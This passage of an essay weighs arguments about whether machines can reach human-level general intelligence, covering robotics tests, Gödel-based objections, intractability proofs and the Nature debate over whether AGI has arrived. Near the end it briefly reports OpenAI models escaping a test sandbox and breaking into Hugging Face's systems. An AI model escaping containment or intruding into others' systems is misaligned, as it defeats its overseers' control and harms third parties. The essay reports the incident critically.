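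Learning systems provide counterexamples. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a robot-control network with about 5 billion weights, built by the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it on videos of people and recordings from many robots, including failed attempts. The laundry recordings came mostly from a small, light pair of robot arms. They then tested whether the network could fold a shirt with a much larger and heavier pair that had never folded laundry.

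Human operators using the small arms usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the network gripped the cloth vertically, which suited the shape of those arms better, although nobody had demonstrated this. Ten operators with an average of 375 hours' practice also tried the task on the large arms for the first time. Given computer-generated pictures of the next step, the network got about as far through the task as they did.

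The network's skill consists of numbers in a computer's memory, so it is encoded in the sense that premise 1 requires. Yet nobody wrote it as instructions, and nobody could easily read it from the weights. Premise 3 is true if "encode" means "describe", but the argument works only if it means "store in any form a computer can use", which makes premise 3 false.

Denning comes close to granting this himself. He says that neural networks will form a machine version of tacit knowledge that people cannot understand, and concludes that "machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs". But if a machine can have its own tacit knowledge, a computer can hold knowledge even when nobody can put it into words. He would have to argue that machines cannot acquire *human* tacit knowledge, and that no machine equivalent could serve the same purpose. The first claim is mostly about whether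 machines can be human-like, and only the second would rule out human-level intelligence.

Denning's warning about safety holds up better. He thinks that machines that can't pick up unspoken context may be impossible to align reliably with what people intend. GPT-6.2 Astra's difficulty in working out what users mean is a small example of this problem.

### Feeling

Denning adds that a robot without a biological body cannot understand how a musician feels while playing, or how the audience feels while listening. What a violinist feels is partly information, such as how strongly the string resists the bow, and sensors can supply much of it. But feeling is also an experience, which a machine might lack even if it played every note as well as the violinist.

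The lack of experience would make the machine different from people. This might matter a good deal to a listener who wants somebody to have meant the music, and it would matter even more to a grieving person who wants company from someone who has also lost a parent. But it would limit what the machine can do only if doing some task well depends on the experience itself, and Denning's examples do not show that.

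### Culture and knowledge held in common

Culture is a harder case. Denning argues that every conversation rests on assumptions from earlier conversations, without end, and that larger language models will not acquire this background. Collins has worked out a more precise version. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, describes the three kinds of tacit knowledge that Collins distinguishes:

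- *Relational* knowledge is what people pass on through apprenticeship but could put into words with enough inquiry.
- *Somatic* knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that machines could in principle have it too, because the body is itself like a machine.
- *Collective* knowledge belongs to a society, like knowing how to ride that bicycle among impatient drivers in a particular city. Collins thinks that no algorithm can capture it.

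Collins thus concedes the point about skill that Denning illustrates with a violinist, and defends only the social part. Lowney asks whether self-driving cars prove Collins and Dreyfus wrong, and answers, "Not really." The cars are some evidence against Collins, since dealing with other drivers is close to his own example of collective knowledge. But traffic is a narrow part of culture, with published rules and few possible moves.

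A better test is what Collins calls repair. People use their knowledge of a situation to fill in or correct one another's incomplete or faulty speech, and they do the same with the output of machines. Someone 69 inches tall who multiplies by 2.54 on a calculator gets 175.26 centimetres, but reports a height of 175 without thinking about it. The rounding depends on knowledge the calculator lacks, that nobody's height stays fixed to a tenth of a millimetre. Collins would accept that a machine had a human grasp of culture if it could repair people's language as well as they repair its output. In 2020 he thought machines were a long way from this.

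Collins thinks that an individual may be able to absorb a culture just by talking with its members, without taking part in its physical activities. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their work. In a test reported in 2006, nine of these physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real specialist. Seven could not tell which were which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

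If a person can acquire a culture through language, a language model could acquire at least part of it the same way. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that such models have brought "startling improvements in language handling" and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He complains that they have no moral compass, because they state fabrications as fluently as facts. That is a serious fault, but a different one from being unable to absorb culture.

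Collins does think a *society* needs bodies. He suggests that a community of intelligent dogs might develop a language, but could not keep words for tennis rackets and cricket bats in use unless it stayed in touch with people. For the same reason, he thinks machines could sustain a human-like culture only if they had human-like bodies. On this view, a language model draws its culture from people who cook, play and fall ill. This is a reason to doubt that machines would keep a human culture going without people, but not that a machine could understand that culture while people are around.

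### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The lack of a body obviously matters for physical work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) says the main difficulty is less agility than doing even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. A robot can dance on a stage that never changes, but every home has different furniture and clutter.

In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), called doing work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Partial success earned no credit, according to *Figure Rented 30 Homes*, by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. The robot failed a trial if it left out even one of the 13 to 15 toys, for example, or if a person had to intervene once for safety. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials,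 or 56%, according to *Robot Enters 30 Unfamiliar Homes* (2026), by another Chinese outlet, ifanr.

All-or-nothing scoring is severe. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 56% of the time if one mistake spoiled the attempt. Even so, people would not keep employing a home help who left the job unfinished 44% of the time.

The robot's control network, Helix 2.5, first learned from recordings of human behaviour. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. A version with the same design and robot training, but without these recordings, succeeded only 9% of the time. This comparison is the most informative part of the test, and it favours the view that robots have lagged because they lacked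 data. Figure says it now gathers about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,400 hours a day. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used just over 100,000 hours of robot recordings in total.

GeekPark's *Figure AI Claims to Have Found a Scaling Law for Robots* (2026) reports that others in the industry say Figure's model does not generalise at all. That seems too harsh about homes and objects, since the towels, toys and beds were all new to the robot. The criticism is fairer about chores, because Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so the test could not show whether it could do a fourth.

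Other results suggest that a robot's performance depends heavily on what is unfamiliar to it. *RxBrain* (2026) tested a robot on chores it had practised, with 100 trials of each. *DAM-VLA* (2026) compared familiar scenes with ones containing new objects, backgrounds and distractions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) replaced the objects in longer tasks and gave a system called VLAct credit for each completed step. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested the older π0.5 model on new tasks in simulation.

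| System | Test | What was new | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxBrain | Setting a table | Nothing | 97% |
| RxBrain | Picking up rubbish | Nothing | 68% |
| DAM-VLA | Picking up and placing objects | Nothing | 91.4% |
| DAM-VLA | Picking up and placing objects | Objects and surroundings | 82.2% |
| VLAct | Tasks with several steps | Objects | 82.5% |
| Helix 2.5 | Complete household chores | Homes and objects | 56% |
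| π0.5 | Short simulated tasks | The tasks themselves | 24% |

Robots now cope fairly well with new objects, less well with new houses, and badly with new tasks. This ranking is only rough because the tests differ so much. π0.5, for instance, failed every time even at some tasks it had trained on, such as fitting a block onto a square peg.

Robots can be taught new jobs through language. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. They then used the spoken instructions to train a second network to give the same directions, and the robot did about as well with the network as it had with a person. This is close to the teaching by spoken or written orders that Turing wanted for his child machine.

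### What a body is needed for

We can infer little about the intelligence of a system that proves theorems from a robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished, just as we can infer little about a mathematician's work from their clumsiness. We would learn more by asking whether knowledge a machine gained without a body remains useful once it has one.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid robot with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a new kitchen, with no training there, the model decided which cartons to throw away and sent the robot back and forth to do it. When a user asked for forgotten medicine that was out of view, the model located it from images it had stored earlier. The paper reports these as demonstrations and doesn't give success rates, but they show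 that a model can direct a body using knowledge it did not gain from having one.

The robot's grip and balance came from the skill library, not from the model. Helix 2.5 is nearly the opposite. It learned its household skills from recordings of behaviour and, unlike Figure's previous system, did not start from a pretrained model of language and images. Children develop reasoning and bodily skill together, but engineers can evidently build much of either without the other.

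Turing's bodiless brain was therefore a reasonable place to start, even for language, the field he thought least suited to it. A machine without a body cannot test for itself how a new fabric folds or whether a new glue holds, but it can ask a person or a laboratory robot to do so, much as theoretical physicists rely on experimenters.

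## Mathematical arguments that the goal cannot be reached

Denning's case against human-level AI depends on what machines can acquire, so better machines could weaken it. A mathematical proof would be much harder to overcome. The oldest attempt at such a proof uses a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem and what Lucas and Penrose made of it

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough that a machine could check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel used the language of arithmetic to write a sentence G that in effect means "this system cannot prove G".

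Suppose the system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic. If it proved G, it could also verify that proof, and would therefore prove that a proof of G exists. But G is the claim that no such proof exists, and a consistent system cannot prove both a claim and its opposite. The system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. Adding G to the axioms does not remove the limitation, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

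Turing preferred to discuss a related result of his own, because it is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions. An engineer can build a second machine, D, that asks M "Will D ever answer 'Yes'?" and then does the opposite of what M predicts. If M answers "No", D answers "Yes". If M answers "Yes", D stays silent forever. M is wrong in both cases. If M never replies, D also stays silent, and M has failed to give the correct answer, "No".

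The British philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine that reasons about arithmetic can prove only what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
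5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he supposed that mathematicians knew of an algorithm that captured every method they trust for establishing truths. Since they trust those methods, they would have to accept that the algorithm is consistent, and therefore that its sentence G is true. But they would then have established something that the algorithm cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that human understanding depends on undiscovered physics. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out.

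### Why people would have to know that they are consistent

Premise 3 is the weak one, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel proved in the same paper that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas's argument therefore works only if people have a way of knowing the system is consistent that the machine lacks. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had made essentially this objection in 1960.

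Mathematicians have good reasons to think that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Lucas needs to know that a far more powerful system is consistent, one that matches everything a mathematician can prove. People have been badly wrong about simpler systems. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obviously true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. The axioms allowed a collection of all the collections that do not contain themselves, and that collection would contain itself if and only if it did not.

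Lucas replied that human inconsistency is more like an occasional fault. A person who notices a contradiction withdraws a claim, whereas an inconsistent formal system of the usual kind can prove any statement, even 0 = 1. He was right about formal systems, but a machine can also be built to withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction.

Penrose's version has much the same difficulty. It shows at most that mathematicians could not know that any particular algorithm both captures all their methods and is consistent. Their brains might still be running such an algorithm. Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could solve.

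People also have similar blind spots. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert this sentence, but that does not show that they are more intelligent than he is.

### Turing's reply: intelligence includes making mistakes

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In his 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought the theorems showed almost exactly that, but that they did not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

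His 1948 report illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. The class had to add 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and Gauss wrote down the answer at once. The 14 numbers are evenly spaced, so their sum is

14 × (15 + 54) ÷ 2 = 483

Turing then imagined that the class got several sums of this type, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199. The ninth number is 112, where the pattern requires 111. Gauss might have missed this and used his shortcut, which gives 17 × (23 + 199) ÷ 2 = 1,887 instead of 1,888. Looking for patterns made Gauss quicker but less reliable than duller children, who would probably have avoided the mistake by adding the numbers one at a time.

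Turing answered the objection that a computer always follows its rules and so cannot make a mistake of this sort. He distinguished "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion". A machine whose circuits work perfectly can still print a false statement, for example because it has generalised from too few cases. If a machine guesses as Gauss did, its statements about arithmetic need not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem does not restrict what it can get right.

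He added that anyone who catches a machine out in this way has beaten only that machine. Another machine may answer the question correctly, and nobody can beat all machines at once. Nor had anyone proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. I think these replies have lasted better than the argument. They are also consistent with the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026, which belong to formal systems with the gaps Gödel described.

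### Lady Lovelace's objection

A much older objection is about originality. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later critics have turned this into a general argument:

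1. A machine does only what its programmers know how to order it to do.
2. To originate something is to produce what nobody knew how to order.
3. A machine therefore cannot originate anything.

Turing noted that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that her remark does not rule out a machine that learns. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any learning machine that a digital computer can imitate.

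Turing's best-known answer is that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he had worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. But he thought his critics wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. In one of his examples, a programmer tells a machine to look for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The machine finds 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The programmer knew how to order the search without knowing how to order "81", so Premise 1 is true of the procedure but false of the result.

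Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, because a roulette wheel is surprising too. Turing expected critics to say that any creativity lay in the person who noticed the surprise. He replied that noticing takes just as much creativity when the surprise comes from a book or another person. His reply is fair, but a better test of originality is whether the result is both new and valuable, as a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations clearly is.

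Turing also argued that the objection applies to people, because nobody can be sure that their original work did not grow out of what they were taught or out of well-known general principles. If a teacher does not deserve the credit for a well-taught pupil's discoveries, a programmer does not automatically deserve the credit for the discoveries of a machine they trained.

Lovelace's description fits a learning machine even less well. The machine's teacher knows little about what goes on inside it, so Turing found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

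Turing compared most human minds to a pile of uranium below critical size, where each arriving neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. If each idea leads on average to 0.8 further ideas, the total, counting the first, comes to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the total keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 ideas. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this way, but he offered the comparison only to make the possibility easier to believe.

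### A theorem about learning to be human-like

Lucas and Lovelace's followers tried to show that a machine could never do certain things. A newer argument grants that thinking is computation and that a suitable program exists, but holds that nobody could find the program in a realistic time. It comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*:

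1. Anyone who builds a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour has to solve a certain learning problem.
2. That problem is intractable.
3. Nobody can therefore build such a machine in practice.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and intractable if no method does. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a computer can finish almost instantly. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

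Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and what people did in them, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ B*ₛ* ÷ B + ε

Here B is the number of possible behaviours, B*ₛ* is the number that people might show in situation *s*, and ε is a margin over guessing. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible by the same standard.

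The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, and the proof continues from there:

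1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it the data from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Ingenia therefore has no fast method.

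Results of this kind assume that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will fail rigorous tests. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole.

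### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) locates the flaw in step 2. He observes that Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, whereas the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on the other data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which researchers have broadly known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is a source from which no fast method can learn.

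The proof would also rule out tasks that machines can do. If one replaces human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, the same steps imply that no machine could learn to classify them, but a neural network had learned to do so by 2012. The steps would even imply that a machine cannot learn to separate bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure may succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy expects that any sound version of the proof will have to define human-like behaviour exactly and account for such biases.

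Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out very difficult algorithms. For example, a person could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy does not consider this failure interesting, and since another person could not predict the messages either, it would hardly distinguish machines from people.

I find this reply convincing. A simpler reason to doubt the conclusion is that the theorem sets such a low standard. Suppose the situation is a stretch of text, the behaviour is the next token, and only one token in 100,000 would be human-like. Guessing would succeed 0.001% of the time, so a language model that was right one time in ten would beat guessing by a factor of 10,000. Van Rooij and her colleagues can answer that success in simple situations will not carry over to complex ones, but an intractability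 theorem describes how difficulty grows, not the size at which a problem becomes hopeless.

The case against calling AGI inevitable is stronger than the mathematical case that it cannot be reached. Nobody has proved that any learning method will reach human-like behaviour, and Guerzhoy agrees. But engineers often succeed without such a guarantee.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds a difficulty for the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Evolution is a physical process and it produced people, so either the task was feasible or an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth. This does not refute the theorem, because evolution did not learn from a record of human behaviour. But children do learn partly from such a record, and if the explanation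 is that they are born with helpful structure, that supports Guerzhoy's point about inductive biases.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, base their argument on the brain itself. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out in a form that one can shorten as follows:

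1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating it requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, roughly, if averages lose essential information about it and its next step depends on a long history. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples. Conversation is another example, because what someone means may depend on everything said so far, and they think nobody could sample enough conversations to train a machine properly. They also hold that the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a billion doubled every second, it would be as large as the quantity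 itself after 30 seconds.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that premise 4 shifts between two claims, that nobody *knows* how to model such systems and that nobody ever *could*. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, and they compare it to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. They often write of "existing" mathematics, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that no adequate new mathematics will be developed.

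Even if premise 4 is true, the argument also depends on premise 2, and Rapaport's objection to that premise seems decisive. He distinguishes *emulating* a system, or reproducing its inner workings in detail, from *simulating* it, or getting the same results by any method. There is no standard human brain to emulate, only many different ones with a range of abilities. A machine has to get within that range, but it doesn't have to predict what any particular person will think next. Similarly, forecasters cannot use a weather model to predict where it will rain on an afternoon two months away, but the model can still produce realistic weather.

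Rapaport also doubts that intelligence requires an accurate model of the world. Every model leaves things out, and a creature that considered everything would never act. People drive, talk and make plans using very incomplete models, and sometimes they crash or miss a joke. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. They may be right that nobody can provide it, which is a good reason to be cautious about where to use such machines. But human drivers have no such guarantee either, and Rapaport would compare the numbers of serious accidents instead.

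### What each argument would rule out

Even a sound argument might leave much of Turing's goal intact. The table supposes, for each one, that its premises are true.

| Argument | Would it rule out human-level performance? | Would it rule out exact human-likeness? | Would it count against people too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, Lucas and Penrose | Only at recognising certain truths of arithmetic | Yes | Yes, unless people can know that their own reasoning is consistent |
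| Lovelace's followers | Yes, wherever a task needs originality | Yes | Yes, if heredity and teaching count as orders |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Not if the machine succeeds in ways that people would not | Yes, in practice, and even a rough likeness | Possibly, since children also learn from examples |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Yes, but only because of premise 2 | Yes | Yes, if acting well requires an exact model of the world |

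Van Rooij and her colleagues say their theorem covers both human-like and human-level systems. But their formal problem counts a behaviour as correct only if a person might show it. If a chess program found a winning move that no person would play, the move would count as incorrect. A machine could therefore fail Ingenia's test completely and still do most intellectual work better than people.

None of this proves that anyone will reach the goal. Guerzhoy thinks that if a human-level language system ever exists, somebody will probably demonstrate one before anyone proves that one is possible.

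## Whether the goal has already been reached

Some researchers think the demonstration Guerzhoy expects has already happened. In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in their Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day recognise the leading language models of the time as the first true examples of AGI. They thought the models were already general and only their performance had to improve, and compared them with ENIAC, which was a general-purpose computer despite being slow and unreliable beside later ones.

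The comparison usefully separates breadth from level, but it overstates the models' abilities. A general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and storage. Nobody had shown that a language model of 2023 could do every intellectual task given enough time. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

### An argument from ordinary standards

Chen and colleagues made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiments). Their argument, which Johnson summarises and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at some length, runs roughly as follows:

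1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human kind of mind or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines the same way.
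4. The leading LLMs converse adequately, win olympiad gold medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of individual people.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of such broad and strong performance.
6. The leading LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it, and on evidence that accumulates across many tests. They also set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, so they take premise 1 for granted. That seems fair if "general" has its ordinary meaning. The other premises have all drawn objections.

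### Test scores and dependable work

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus attacked premises 4 and 5 in *Nature*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, argues that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the confusion of real situations. Developers also train models on material very similar to the tests. A high score may therefore reveal little about how a model copes when circumstances change. The paper compares this to a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people. The birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody would infer that they could reason about people.

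They add that researchers originally used "artificial general intelligence" to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of their main authorities, but it measures intelligence entirely by the rewards an agent earns, whatever goes on inside the agent. The definition supports their demand for more varied tests but counts against their other complaint, that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure.

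Events have since weakened part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case. When they replied, models were poor at some unfamiliar tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, but by September GPT-6 Astra had learned nearly all of those games. They had also discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through neglect. That objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have not neglected.

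Their doubts about reliability have held up better. Huxiu's *GPT-6 Is Already This Strong, So Why Won't We Call It AGI?* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, reports that GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if 80% was required. The essay also describes an AI that managed a shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

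In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell explains why such failures are hard to anticipate. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when the question is reworded. This matters for premise 5 because strong performance on one task is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and they find such a small effect hard to reconcile with general intelligence. This is the least persuasive part of their reply, because people had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years while economies hardly grew, and a capable machine will add little to output until businesses reorganise their work around it.

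### Mistakes and independence

Chen and colleagues use premise 2 to answer the objection that models make mistakes. They accept that models state falsehoods. But people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert with confidence, so if mistakes ruled out general intelligence, no human would have it.

That is true, and Turing made a similar point about infallibility. But the number of mistakes matters less than whether whoever makes them can tell where they are likely to be. Suppose a specialist and a model each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. The specialist marks 15 answers as doubtful, including 9 of her mistakes. A colleague who checks those 15 can then correct all but one of the 10. The model marks none, so a colleague who checks 15 of its answers at random can expect to find one or two mistakes and miss the rest.

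In an experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their verdicts often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave firm answers. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, but the inflated research write-ups that Epoch AI described in October 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Such overconfidence limits how far one can rely on a model. Many people are overconfident too, so whether it also counts against general intelligence depends on how severe it is.

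Other critics hold that a generally intelligent system must form and pursue its own goals. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not set their own goals, and that even agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent, even though it had no initiative.

In a discussion of the article on Daily Nous, one reader, Will Conner, thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations, and complained that the oracle example does not address this. His objection does not distinguish choosing what to care about from working out intermediate goals toward an assigned end. The oracle example counts against requiring the first ability. The second does seem necessary for solving hard problems, but current agents have it. A model playing ARC-AGI-3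 has to work out the goal of each game, and OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours.

AI agents sometimes take intermediate steps that nobody wanted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a July disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later acknowledged that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. The incident is alarming evidence of resourcefulness, but it does not show that the models had a goal of their own.

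### Human tasks or a non-human standard

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. When critics object that LLMs have no bodies, they answer that requiring one is an anthropocentric bias, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that this answer shifts the standard, since the definition is itself anthropocentric and takes its list of tasks from people. Story allows that the alien might be intelligent, but if it lacks core human abilities, such as motor control, it does not have general intelligence by that definition.

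One could defend Chen and colleagues by saying that moving an arm is not a cognitive task. That deals with bodies, but learning on the job is a harder case. Remembering a mistake and doing better for months afterwards is plainly a cognitive task, and nearly every adult can do it. A model with fixed weights can do it only through notes and records. If human tasks set the standard, this gap counts heavily against premise 4. If they don't, Chen and colleagues need another way to decide which abilities a system must have, and they can't get one from a list of exams designed for people.

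They partly answer a related complaint, that models need far more examples than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The answer is only partial because slow learning matters where examples are scarce.

### Whether a machine's origins matter

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked premises 3 and 5 in the same discussion. He began with Block's lookup table, which could give intelligent answers without being intelligent. He then argued that it is not a bias to treat people and computers differently when they give the same answers, because we should use everything we know when we infer intelligence from behaviour, including how the system came about.

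Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. In an ordinary shop, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, whereas engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text. Maudlin would give more credit to a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

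He is right that origins are evidence. A teacher who learns that a pupil has seen the model answer will think less of a good essay. Language models have seen an enormous number of model answers, so their results on familiar examinations deserve little weight. The concern has much less force against a proof that appeared in no training text, or success at a game that nobody outside the test had played.

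Another reader asked whether performance alone could ever be good enough to count as intelligence, and Maudlin said no. By intelligence he means doing things in roughly the way people do them, so better results from a machine that works differently could never persuade him. He and Chen and colleagues therefore disagree less about LLMs than about what "intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues are asking whether the machine has general competence, while Maudlin is asking something closer to whether it is human-like.

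### Discoveries that few people could make

Chen and colleagues said in February that models had met only the first two of their three levels of evidence. The third, which they called superhuman, was revolutionary scientific discovery. The mathematical results of the following autumn come close to that level. Very few people have solved a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes, and a machine's contribution to that solution far exceeds what anyone requires of a person to consider them generally intelligent.

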